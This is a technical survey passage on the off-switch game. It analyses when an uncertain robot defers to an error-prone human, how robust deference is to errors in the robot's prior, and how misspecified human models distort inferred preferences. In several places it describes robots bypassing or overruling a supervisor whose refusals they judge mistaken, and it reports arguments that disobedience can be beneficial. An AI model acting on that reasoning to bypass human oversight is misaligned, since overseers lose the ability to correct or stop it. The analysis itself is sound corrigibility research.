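| Robot's belief about U | Chance of harm | A | B | Highest error rate at which it defers |
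|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 40% | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| Uniform from −10 to 90 | 10% | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Uniform from −1 to 99 | 1% | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |
| 99% chance of 10, 1% chance of −500 | 1% | 9.9 | 5 | 34% |

Neth's robot assigns a 10 percent probability to the booking being harmful, but it stops deferring at an error rate well below 10 percent. The possible harms average only 5 and the benefits average 45, so a mistaken refusal loses far more than a mistaken approval. For a uniform belief from −a to b, the highest error rate at which the robot still defers is a²/(a² + b²), which makes the tolerated odds of error the square of the odds of harm. When the odds of harm are 1 to 9, Harriet's odds of error can be at most 1 to 81.

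The last row of the table shows that a robot can be nearly sure that a plan is good and still tolerate a lot of human error, as long as it allows for a small chance of disaster. It tolerates less error when it is confident that little can go wrong.

Multiplying every utility by a thousand also multiplies A and B by a thousand, so the limit does not change. If people err at the same rate on large decisions as on small ones, raising the stakes gives the robot no extra reason to ask.

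The formula also shows how precisely a designer needs to know e. Each extra percentage point of error reduces the margin of 8 in Russell's example by 0.26, and the margin of 0.5 in Neth's by 0.41. Suppose the designer assumes a 5 percent error rate but allows for 10 percent contamination of the human model, so the true rate could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.5 percent. Russell's robot defers at every rate in that range, while Neth's does not defer at any. If the designer knows only that the rate is below 2 percent, Russell's robot still defers, but whether Neth's does depends on the exact rate.

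### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

Harriet may be more prone to one kind of mistake than the other. Let v be the probability that she refuses a good action, and w the probability that she approves a harmful one. Deferring is then worth (1 − v)A − wB. A robot that would otherwise act defers only if

vA ≤ (1 − w)B,

which means that the good she would block must not exceed the harm she would stop. Neth's robot abandons deference once v passes about 1.2 percent, even if Harriet never approves a bad room. But if she never refuses a good room, the robot has no reason to bypass her, however many bad ones she approves. At worst she approves everything, and asking her changes nothing. A robot inclined to act therefore has a motive to go around an over-cautious supervisor but not around a careless one.

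Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) give a version of this calculation in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They objected that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because its human followed a fixed, sometimes irrational rule instead of maximising a utility function. They model an erring human as a rational player with a random utility function, who maximises her real utility with some probability and its negative otherwise. Chance first draws U and then her type, and the robot sees neither. Grouping the cases by her type and the sign of U gives four small games. The human and the robot have the same goal in two of them and are opponents in the other two.

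The robot's best choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that U is zero or more, the average of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that she decides correctly in each case. These give the formula above. (In the theorem as printed, the last term contains the probability that she correctly refuses a harmful action. The proof has the probability that she wrongly approves it, which is right.)

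Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic to model an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the robot in this version never learns her preferences. The first objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options the only possible mistake is to choose the worse one.

A more serious limitation is that the five numbers are enough only if Harriet's chance of error doesn't depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. Wängberg and colleagues nevertheless present the result as covering any pattern of human error. Suppose that in Russell's hotel example Harriet guesses whether a room is good or bad when its value is within 10 of zero, and is otherwise always right. She then decides correctly about 11/12 of the good rooms and 7/8 of the bad ones. Calculating the value of deferring from the five numbers gives 15.5, but the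 correct value is 17.5, because she makes mistakes only about rooms where a mistake loses little.

### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

The Boltzmann-rational human makes mistakes of this cheap kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied her in the original paper, for a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If she approves an action with probability π(U), the deference margin is

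σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

A correction is an answer that overrules what the robot would have done alone. π′ is the rate at which the human's approval probability rises with U. The second term is what the robot would lose if her corrections came at random. The first term is what it gains because she is more likely to refuse an action the worse it is. As β grows, the approval curve flattens and this gain shrinks.

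If μ is zero, random corrections would not reduce expected utility, so the robot defers however noisy the human is. A robot that is certain of U defers only to a human who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the boundary between these extremes but gave no simple formula for it.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found one. A robot with a normal belief defers to a Boltzmann-rational human if and only if

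|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With μ at 10 and σ at 20, the right side is 20 when β is 10, so the robot defers. When β is 25, the right side is 8, so the robot acts without asking. The robot switches between the two at β = 20. Halving its standard deviation σ would lower that threshold to a quarter of its value, β = 5.

The proof starts from a symmetry. Reversing the sign of every utility in the robot's belief turns a robot that would act into one that would switch off, but leaves the margin unchanged. It is therefore enough to consider a μ of zero or more, where the alternative to deferring is acting. Deferring differs from acting only when Harriet says no, so the margin is minus the average of U / (1 + exp(U/β)). This fraction can be rewritten as

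exp(−U/2β) · U / (exp(U/2β) + exp(−U/2β)).

Multiplying a normal curve by exp(−U/2β) lowers its mean by σ²/(2β) and otherwise only rescales the curve by a constant. The remaining factor is an odd function of U, and its average over the shifted curve has the same sign as the new mean, μ − σ²/(2β), or is zero when that mean is zero. The margin has the opposite sign, so it is positive exactly when μ is below σ²/(2β).

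At the threshold, the robot and Harriet are equally reliable judges of the action, whatever the stakes. Suppose the robot knew that the action was worth either 20 or −20. With μ at 10 and σ at 20, its odds that the action was good would be about 2.7 to 1, so it would be right 73 percent of the time if it acted. Harriet is right about such an action 88 percent of the time at β = 10, but only 69 percent at β = 25. For an action worth u or −u, the robot's odds of being right are exp(2|μ|u/σ²) and hers are exp(u/β), so whichever of them is more reliable at one level of stakes is more reliable at every level.

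At that point, with β at 20, Harriet answers wrongly 31 percent of the time on average. If her error rate were constant, the same robot would stop deferring at 22 percent. The difference is proportionally much larger in Neth's example. His robot would defer to a Boltzmann-rational Harriet up to a β of about 6.6, where she answers wrongly nearly 8 percent of the time, but it would stop at 1.2 percent if her error rate were constant. To predict whether a robot will defer to people, its designer therefore has to know both how often they err and whether they err less when more is at stake.

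Under the Boltzmann model, higher stakes do favor deference. Doubling every utility for the robot that acted at β = 25 gives it a μ of 20 and a σ of 40. The right side of the condition rises from 8 to 32, and the robot defers. A Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reduce expected utility by at most about 0.28β, because the function u / (1 + exp(u/β)) never exceeds that amount. The robot therefore defers whenever min(A, B) is at least 0.28β, whatever the shape of its belief.

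Real people presumably make both kinds of mistake. Harriet may think harder about large decisions and still press the wrong button one time in a hundred. As the stakes grow, the expected loss from her Boltzmann errors levels off, while the expected loss from her slips grows in proportion. The slips therefore determine whether the robot defers on the largest decisions, and the limit for constant errors applies. A designer who fitted only a Boltzmann model to her choices would expect the robot to defer on these decisions. The robot would do so because it would also be unaware of the slips, but it might stop if it later learned about them.

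In all these cases, a single robot is less willing to defer to a noisier human, but this does not hold in every setting. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) considers a robot that is designed to preserve people's ability to achieve their goals and can ask a person to confirm a command several times. As the person's error rate rises, the robot at first asks more often. At higher error rates it asks less often, because she becomes more likely to fail to confirm a correct command.

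With two robots, greater human error can even increase deferral. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each robot choose between two actions or ask for supervision from a human who decides correctly with a fixed probability. The robots don't know whether each one's best action depends on what the other does. In some parameter regions, one of the robots asks for supervision more often as the human becomes less reliable. Agrawal and colleagues show that two robots that would each defer alone may not do so together, unless the effects of their actions simply add together.

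### Forced choices that look like mistakes

In the models so far, the robot knew Harriet's error rate and its belief about U was given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the belief arises. Harriet first sends the robot a set of comparisons between options. The robot uses them to estimate her utilities, picks a new option to recommend, then either implements it, leaves things as they are or lets her decide. When she compares two options, she judges the utility of each with an independent, normally distributed error. Like a Boltzmann-rational person, she therefore errs mostly when the options are close in utility.

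A robot that is certain of a noisy human's utilities never defers to her. A robot that is uncertain about them defers if its estimate of her noise is small enough relative to its uncertainty. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a noisy human, which agrees with the earlier results. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a person who makes no random errors but can't distinguish options whose utilities differ by less than a fixed amount, and who says when she can't.

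In the later paper, Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the human sent 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred. Three methods of approximating the full posterior led to broadly similar decisions, though they differed considerably in how much computation they needed. The choice of approximation seems to matter much less than representing uncertainty at all. This is encouraging because Neth worries that exact Bayesian updating is intractable, but the robots in these simulations used the correct model of the noise in her comparisons.

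The same paper identifies a source of apparent error other than carelessness, which is that Harriet may care about several things she can't easily trade off. Suppose a new hotel is 40 better than her usual one for comfort and 20 worse for her savings. If she has to choose, she weighs comfort against savings, and the weights vary from one occasion to the next. With equal weights, the new hotel comes out 10 ahead. But if the weight on comfort has a standard deviation of 0.1, she will reject the hotel about 5 percent of the time. If the hotel were 10 better on both counts, she would never reject it, because it would come out 10 ahead whatever the weights.

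To a robot that assumes she has a single utility function, her rejections look like random mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues show that her choices then fit a noisy-human model in which the noise is proportional to

|ν₁(x) − ν₁(y) − (ν₂(x) − ν₂(y))|,

where ν₁ and ν₂ are her two utility functions and x and y are the options. The noise is greatest when the considerations conflict. A perfectly rational person can therefore appear unreliable on exactly the questions that involve a real trade-off. An apparent error rate of 5 percent is low, but it is four times what Neth's robot would tolerate. Whether these are errors at all depends on whether she has a settled weighting that her choices sometimes fail to express. If she doesn't, the robot is comparing her answers with a utility function that she doesn't have.

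Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the human say that she can't compare the options, and to have the robot learn several utility functions. If she is otherwise rational, neither acting nor doing nothing is then ever clearly better than deferring. This result is weaker than the original theorem, because the robot may also be unable to rank deferring above the alternatives. They expect the robot to defer more often in practice, since several utilities are harder to estimate than one. They also criticise the usual way of collecting preferences for training language models, which makes people choose one of two answers even if they can't compare them.

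### Listening and then ignoring the answer

Good's theorem about free information applies to learning from Harriet's answer but not to obeying it. Neth uses the case with the 1.2 percent limit to show that this difference matters. At an error rate of 2 percent, deferring is worth slightly less to his robot than the 40 it would get by booking at once.

If Harriet says no, the probability that she would like the room is (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16 percent. A room she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8. The robot would therefore book despite her refusal if it were free to ignore her answer, and asking first would have an expected value of exactly 40, the same as not asking. Deferring is worth less because the robot must accept her refusal even though booking has a higher expected value.

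In general, a robot inclined to act expects deferring to be worse than acting exactly when it expects the action to be worthwhile even after a refusal, so both begin at the same human error rate. Below that rate, the robot would follow the human's answer anyway, so it loses nothing by committing to obey. Above it, the robot expects deferring to be worse only because it would have to obey a refusal it would rather overrule. If its design carries out her answer automatically, the robot has a reason not to ask. If the design leaves the final decision to the robot, it can ask and then overrule her, which Neth considers no improvement.

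Neth gives several reasons why a robot might expect misleading answers. It may mishear a yes as a no. People also lie about their preferences, deceive themselves about them, or misstate them to gain an advantage. A designer could try to build a robot that assigns zero probability to misleading answers, and such a robot would always defer. Neth doubts that this is feasible, depending on how the robot is trained, and adds that a robot with such a naive model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy. For any error rate above zero, there is some degree of confidence at which the robot stops deferring, so this result holds even if a 1 percent rate is too pessimistic.

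Neth argues that even if robots deferred in almost all cases, a single failure might be irreversible, and that nobody has given good reasons to think failures would be extremely rare. He borrows an example from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would accept this, and thinks they might answer wrongly, it goes ahead without asking. By the formula for constant errors, the robot would still ask if it thought there was even a small chance that people would hate an orange sky enough, so the danger is a robot that is sure they wouldn't mind very much.

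### Whether a robot should obey a mistaken person

Russell's example of a self-driving car with a two-year-old passenger shows that failing to defer is not always a fault. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what is lost by making a robot obey a person who makes mistakes.

In one model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot decides whether to obey. She knows her own preferences but may give a poor order, and the robot learns about her preferences from all her orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that takes the best action according to its posterior average of her preferences never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. They also prove that the two robots behave identically if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Always obeying a person who makes mistakes therefore sacrifices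 some value, because the robot can't do better than she does.

As the robot learns, it disobeys more. If its estimate converges on the human's true preferences, it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best ones available. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that she might care about, the eventual gain from disobedience was larger when the human was noisier, but it took longer to appear because her orders revealed less about what she wanted.

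These theorems calculate expectations using the robot's own prior and human model, so they establish a benefit from disobedience only if both are correct. Milli and colleagues say that both will almost certainly be wrong in practice, and that the errors can make a robot overconfident and less obedient than it should be. They recommend that designers aim in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but choose methods that err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

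One such method is to act on the preferences that make her orders most probable, without using a prior. In the Boltzmann model, her orders depend only on her preferences divided by β. Assuming the wrong β therefore multiplies the robot's whole estimate of her preferences by a positive constant, which doesn't change how it ranks the actions. Milli and colleagues found that such a robot takes the same actions as it would with the correct β. It is also at least as likely to follow her first order as any other robot in their comparison that acts on an estimate of her preferences. The theoretically optimal robot isn't protected against a wrong β in this way, because it combines her orders with a prior, and β determines how much weight each receives.

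Neth accepts that overruling Harriet can be rational. If the robot's prior is reasonable and her refusal is probably a mistake, an outside observer might well approve. But with a strange prior, the same calculation leads the robot to overrule her when she is right. Researchers proposed robots that are uncertain about human preferences because they found it too hard to write down a correct reward function. If people can make mistakes, someone has to supply a good prior over human preferences instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

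## How much error in the prior the decision to defer survives

If the human can make mistakes, a robot's decision to defer depends on its prior, which will be wrong to some degree. Research on the off-switch game offers little on how wrong the prior can be before that decision changes. Wängberg and colleagues let the robot's belief take any shape, so a designer can check individual priors, but they don't consider a range of priors. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and the robot both know the prior and the level of noise, and leave the effect of the prior on their results to future work. With an ε-contamination class, a designer can check a range of priors at once. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for the off-switch game, so the bounds below are a new derivation, though the algebra is short.

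### Contaminating the belief about U

Suppose a designer intends the robot to have a certain base belief about U, such as the uniform belief from −40 to 60 in Russell's hotel example. Errors in specifying or training the robot then replace a share ε of that belief with q, a distribution that an adversary chooses to make the deference margin as small as possible. For a human who approves an action with probability π(U), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the margin as the smaller of two averages:

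- E[−U·(1 − π(U))], which is what the robot gains by asking instead of acting;
- E[U·π(U)], which is what it gains by asking instead of switching itself off.

Contamination changes each average to (1 − ε) times its base value plus ε times its value under q. The value under q can't fall below the lowest value the bracketed expression takes at any single U, so the adversary does the most damage by putting all of q on the U where that lowest value occurs. The worst margin therefore depends on the base averages and on the largest expected loss Harriet's mistakes can cause at a single value of U.

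The adversary has to choose q before Harriet answers, because the robot has to decide whether to ask her before it knows her answer. In the earlier posterior ranges for her rejected plan, the adversary could choose q after the answer. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) compares the two orders for decision-makers who guard against the worst case, and shows that letting the adversary wait can amount to using priors from outside the original class. A robot that defers has nothing left to decide after the answer, so only the order in which the adversary chooses first matters here.

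If the worst margin is positive, a robot with any prior in the class will defer. The worst margin also matters for the benefit guarantee. Suppose the robot has the base belief, but the real frequencies of good and bad hotels follow another member of the class. The robot still defers, and if its human model is right, people gain on average at least the worst margin from being asked, compared with the better of always booking and never booking.

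### A human who never errs

Asking a perfectly rational Harriet never loses anything, so neither expression in brackets is negative at any U, and the adversary can do no worse than add zero. The worst margin is

(1 − ε) · min(A, B).

In the hotel example, 10 percent contamination lowers the margin from 8 to no less than 7.2, and 90 percent lowers it to no less than 0.8. The robot still defers in both cases, no matter how large the adversary makes the utilities. Even if the adversary replaced the entire prior, it could only make the robot indifferent.

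### Errors at a constant rate

Now suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability e whatever the stakes, and no action can be worth less than −m or more than M. To make the robot act without asking, the adversary puts q on M. Harriet wrongly refuses such an action with probability e, so asking about it loses eM on average. To make the robot switch itself off, the adversary puts q on −m, where her wrong approvals lose em. The worst margin is the smaller of

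(1 − ε)[B − e(A + B)] − εeM

and

(1 − ε)[A − e(A + B)] − εem.

In the hotel example with an error rate of 5 percent, the terms in square brackets equal 6.7 and 16.7. If no booking can be worth more than 1,000, the robot stops deferring when ε passes 6.7/56.7, or about 12 percent. With a cap of 10,000, it stops at 1.3 percent. Without a cap, any amount of contamination can end deference. An adversary who controls a thousandth of the prior can do so by placing it on a booking worth a little over 134,000. In all these cases the contamination adds between 118 and 134 to the expected value of booking, so a tiny chance of a vast benefit affects deference about as much as a moderate chance of a large one.

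The robot thus bypasses Harriet when it overestimates how good the action might be, because she might refuse it by mistake. If it instead overestimates how harmful the action might be, it switches itself off, because she might approve a disaster by mistake. With harms capped at 1,000, this takes 25 percent contamination, and the resulting robot is useless but harmless. The outcome is worse if the disasters are real and the robot keeps its base belief, which doesn't account for them. It then goes on asking Harriet, who approves one disaster in twenty, and above 25 percent contamination people would be better off on average with no robot.

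A robot that only slightly favors deferring stops deferring after much less contamination of its prior. At an error rate of 1 percent, Neth's robot, whose belief runs from −10 to 90, favors deferring by a margin of only 0.09. The adversary can end deference by moving 9 percent of the prior to 90, which is already the top of the robot's range. For Russell's robot at a 5 percent error rate, the adversary would have to move 69 percent of the prior to the top of that robot's range.

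### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

If Harriet is Boltzmann-rational, her mistakes about any single action, good or harmful, lose at most about 0.28β on average. For very large utilities the loss falls towards zero, because the chance of a mistake shrinks faster than the stakes grow. The worst margin is therefore

(1 − ε) · base margin − 0.28εβ,

and the adversary gains nothing from enormous utilities. Its best choice is an action worth about 1.28β, about which she is wrong 22 percent of the time.

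With β at 10, the base margin in the hotel example is about 6.5, and the decision to defer survives any contamination of the prior up to 70 percent. Harriet then answers wrongly about 14 percent of the time on average, nearly three times as often as when her error rate is a constant 5 percent, but her mistakes are about rooms that are neither very good nor very bad.

The last row of the table adds a 1 percent chance that Harriet, who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, accidentally reverses her intended answer.

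| How Harriet errs | Contamination that ends deference, cap of 1,000 | Cap of 10,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | None |
| 5% of the time at all stakes | 12% | 1.3% | Any |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 10 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational, plus 1% slips | 38% | 5.9% | Any |

The sensitivity of deference to the prior therefore depends on what the human model assumes about rare, enormous stakes. A designer who watched Harriet book ordinary hotels could hardly tell the last two rows apart, since a 1 percent slip rate is easy to miss among much more frequent errors. Yet if utilities have no cap, any amount of contamination in the prior might stop the robot that expects slips from deferring, while the other robot would still defer at 70 percent contamination.

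### Whether people err less when more is at stake

The adversary's damage is bounded only if U multiplied by the chance of a wrong refusal stays bounded. If the stakes rise a hundredfold, the error rate has to fall about a hundredfold, so it isn't enough for people to be somewhat more careful with large decisions.

There is good evidence that people make fewer mistakes when one option is much better than the other. In *The gradual nature of economic errors*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2022) studied choices with an objectively correct answer and found that errors became gradually more frequent as the options' expected values came closer together. The correct answer matters because without one, researchers have to infer a person's preferences from her choices, and using a Boltzmann model to do so assumes the pattern they are looking for.

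Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared the two kinds of error. They used data on 80 people who each chose between 100 pairs of lotteries, then faced the same pairs again several days later. One model gave each person a constant chance of making a mistake. The other added normally distributed noise to the difference in value between the lotteries, so mistakes became rarer as the difference grew. Since nobody knew the participants' true preferences, Carbone and Hey combined each model with nine theories of how people value lotteries.

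The constant-error model generally fitted better, but each model was clearly the better fit for many people. For some individuals, all nine constant-error versions outranked all nine versions with noise. Carbone and Hey concluded that it would be seriously misleading to look for one best model for everybody. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, studied two samples of 46 people who each made 90 such choices. Their best-fitting model had preferences that varied from one occasion to the next, plus a constant chance of a "tremble", a slip unrelated to preferences. The constant error rate was thus one component of a mixture, much as in the last row of the table.

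An error rate that stays constant across modest lottery prizes might still fall when people stand to gain or lose far more. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether large payments reduce well-known reasoning errors, such as ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. Their 1,236 participants were college students in Nairobi, who could earn a bonus of either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus exceeded their typical monthly income and made them spend about 40 percent longer on the problems. In five of the six tasks, however, the error rate was statistically indistinguishable between the two bonuses, and in the sixth it fell only modestly. Even with the larger bonus, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. A hundredfold drop, to match the rise in stakes, would have put them below 1 percent. The 68 researchers and students asked to predict the results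 had expected much larger improvements.

This is strong evidence against assuming that high stakes make mistakes disappear. But the puzzles were hard, and Enke and colleagues suspect that many participants lacked problem-solving skills rather than motivation. In the off-switch game, Harriet already knows U. Deciding whether she wants a hotel room is easier than any question in the experiment, but working out the consequences of a complicated plan may be just as hard. Enke and colleagues also cite studies of strategic games in which higher stakes often brought people's play closer to equilibrium.

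The contaminating outcomes are also rare, which may make people worse at recognising them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target among other items. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that targets appear in well under 1 percent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where a miss can be fatal. The high stakes don't seem to prevent misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

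A supervisor who sees hundreds of good plans for every disastrous one is in a similar position to someone searching images for a rare target, although judging a proposal is a different task. Suppose Harriet wrongly approves 30 percent of the rare disasters and still errs 5 percent of the time on ordinary bookings. With harms capped at 1,000, the contamination level at which people would be better off without the robot then falls from 25 percent to 5 percent. Her mistaken approvals weaken the benefit guarantee but give the robot no motive to bypass her, because only mistaken refusals do that.

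*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced it by mixing in practice cases with known targets and telling people afterwards how they had done. But the benefit depended on how often the practice cases contained the same kind of target, so drills might not prepare a supervisor for a new kind of disaster.

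Using several reviewers could also reduce errors at all stakes. If three people each err independently 5 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. In the hotel example, the contamination needed to end deference then rises from 12 to 52 percent with a cap of 1,000, and from 1.3 to about 10 percent with a cap of 10,000. But people who see the same proposal are unlikely to err independently, and the evidence on second opinions is mixed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of observers missed fewer targets, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites an experiment in which pairs of searchers did no better.

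In the experiments, people err less when one option is clearly better, but some errors seem to remain at any stakes, so neither model fits on its own. For the largest decisions, a designer should therefore expect deference to be as fragile as it is under the constant-error model, rather than to have the 70 percent tolerance of the Boltzmann model.

### Smaller classes of priors

A critic might object that arbitrary contamination allows errors no sensible designer would make, such as a robot giving a 12 percent chance to a hotel booking being worth 1,000 when its intended range stopped at 60. One way to exclude such errors is to cap utilities. A cap is easy to defend for hotels but harder for a plan that would affect everyone, since the designer would have to know how much people could possibly gain from it.

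Another answer is to restrict the shape of q, and Berger and Berliner's classes offer two ways to do so. The first requires the robot's whole belief to have a single peak. The adversary can then no longer put all of q on one distant value, so its best choice is to spread q evenly from 60 up to the cap. For the Harriet who errs 5 percent of the time, this raises the contamination needed to end deference from 12 to 20 percent with a cap of 1,000, and from 1.3 to 2.6 percent with a cap of 10,000. Without a cap, any amount of contamination still ends deference.

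Requiring q to be symmetric as well makes far more difference. If q has a single peak and is symmetric around 10, the average of the base belief, deference survives contamination up to 93 percent without a cap. A symmetric q can add enormous benefits only by adding harms of nearly the same size, and Harriet stops 95 percent of the harms. The ratio of benefits to harms therefore matters more than their size. At a 5 percent error rate, contamination favors acting over asking only if its expected benefit is more than 19 times its expected harm. A designer who could rule out errors that lopsided in either direction wouldn't need a cap, but a robot considering the climate plan that turns the sky orange could easily make one.

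The density-ratio class excludes new outcomes. Russell's robot, facing a 5 percent error rate, defers as long as its probabilities for existing outcomes are off by a factor of less than about 2.9 in either direction. Neth's robot, facing a 1 percent error rate, stops deferring at a factor of about 1.1. For a familiar kind of decision, a designer might reasonably hope to get the probabilities right to within a factor of 2.9, but hardly to within 1.1.

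Even the class of arbitrary contaminations leaves out a robot that is simply too confident. Contamination can add anything to the robot's belief, but it can't remove more than a share ε of the probability that the base belief gives to any outcome. By Agrawal and colleagues' condition, a robot whose belief is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 20 defers to a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 10, but if the standard deviation is 14, it acts without asking. The narrower belief has much thinner tails, so it isn't in the contamination class around the wider one for any ε below 1. A designer who has checked the robot's tolerance for contamination still has to check that its prior is wide enough.

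## How far a wrong model of human choice distorts the preferences inferred from it

A real robot would have to learn most of what it believes about U by watching what people choose, and a wrong model of how they choose can make it confident about the wrong preferences. It then has little reason to defer to people, and when it acts alone it pursues something they don't want.

Two papers on how large the error in the inferred preferences can be appear to disagree. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) concludes that better human models can be expected to give better inferences. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Both study inverse reinforcement learning from a person's *policy*,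 the probability that she takes each action in each situation.

### Small adversarial errors

In Hong and colleagues' analysis, the robot picks the reward parameters θ that make the observed behaviour most probable under its human model, without using a prior. They measure the error in that model by *KL divergence* (the relative entropy in Miller and Dunson's method). This is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's real probability to its assumed probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. It is zero for a perfect model.

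The paper's first theorem concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model the robot uses and any actions it has seen, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose true parameters are at least half the largest possible distance from the ones the robot infers. (The paper states this for squared distances, where the fraction should be a quarter.) The actions the robot saw are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data.

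Suppose the robot has inferred preferences θ from the actions it observed, and let θ* be a very different value. The proof constructs a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that if her true preferences are θ*, she is unusually likely to choose an action within a tiny window around each of the observed ones. The windows can be so narrow that they hardly affect her behaviour overall. A robot that accounted for them would infer θ*, but a robot using the standard model infers θ. Bayesian brittleness arises in the same way, from a mismatch exactly where the data fell.

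Hong and colleagues doubt that this would happen in practice. The person's bias would have to coincide with the actions the robot happened to observe, and she would have to be much less likely to take almost identical actions just outside the windows.

### A bound for well-behaved models

Their second theorem excludes such people by a condition called *strong log-concavity*. As θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. If θ̂ is the inferred value, then on average

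‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL divergence.

The left side is the squared distance between the inferred and the true parameters. The divergence on the right is averaged over the situations the person gets into, given her true preferences, so errors in the robot's model about situations she never encounters do not increase it.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Give each θ a penalty, equal to the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the robot's model assigns to her actions. The robot chooses θ̂ because its penalty is the lowest. No θ can have a lower penalty than a perfect model of her behaviour would, and the penalty of θ* exceeds that minimum by exactly the KL divergence. The penalties of θ* and θ̂ therefore differ by at most the KL divergence. Since the penalty curves upwards with curvature c or more, two such points can't be far apart. (The published proof follows a longer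 route and mislabels one term as a KL divergence, but the bound still holds in this case.)

How useful the bound is depends on c. Suppose θ is the strength of Harriet's preference for one hotel over another, in units of β, and the robot assumes she is Boltzmann-rational. The curvature is then the product of her two choice probabilities, which is 0.25 if she is indifferent but only 0.0066 if θ is 5. If her preference could be anything from −2 to 2, the factor 2/c is 19. For a range of −5 to 5 it is about 300, and for −10 to 10 about 44,000. The bound weakens as the range widens because strong preferences all produce nearly the same behaviour.

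Suppose θ is 5 and Harriet accidentally reverses her choice 1 percent of the time, but the robot's model leaves out these slips. The KL divergence is only 0.005. The robot infers 4.08, an error of 0.92, which is within the 1.25 that the bound allows for the range from −5 to 5. If θ were 10, the robot would infer 4.59. It would never infer more than 4.6, however strong her preference was, so a small error in the human model can make an overwhelming preference look like a fairly strong one.

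Log-concavity can also fail altogether. Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity by saying that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. But they also describe a small maze in which going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up fits two separate ranges of θ equally well.

Next, they bound the KL divergence for two well-known human biases. One is myopia. A *discount rate* γ is the value a person puts on a reward one step later, as a fraction of its value now. If the robot assumes a rate γ̃ and her real rate is γ*, the divergence is at most

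2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)).

The other bias is a false belief about the *dynamics*, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. For example, people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. The bound is also proportional to the size of this bias.

These formulas show that the divergence goes to zero as the bias does, but their constants are too large for the bounds to be useful. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the myopia bound is 500. A model that assumed the person picked one of the five actions completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

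The experiments are more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated a person in three small grid mazes who could head for a goal worth θ, past pools of lava, or stop early at a waypoint worth 1. Her moves went astray 30 percent of the time. The robot had to infer only θ, whose true value was 3. The simulated person was either myopic or too confident that her moves would succeed. The error in θ grew with the KL divergence, and small divergences came with small errors. They found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning to fly.

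Hong and colleagues also collected flights by 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's model of the human combined a near-optimal pilot with the imitation policy. As the imitation policy's share rose, the error in the inferred position fell, and there was no sign that a small error in the model could cause a large error in the inference.

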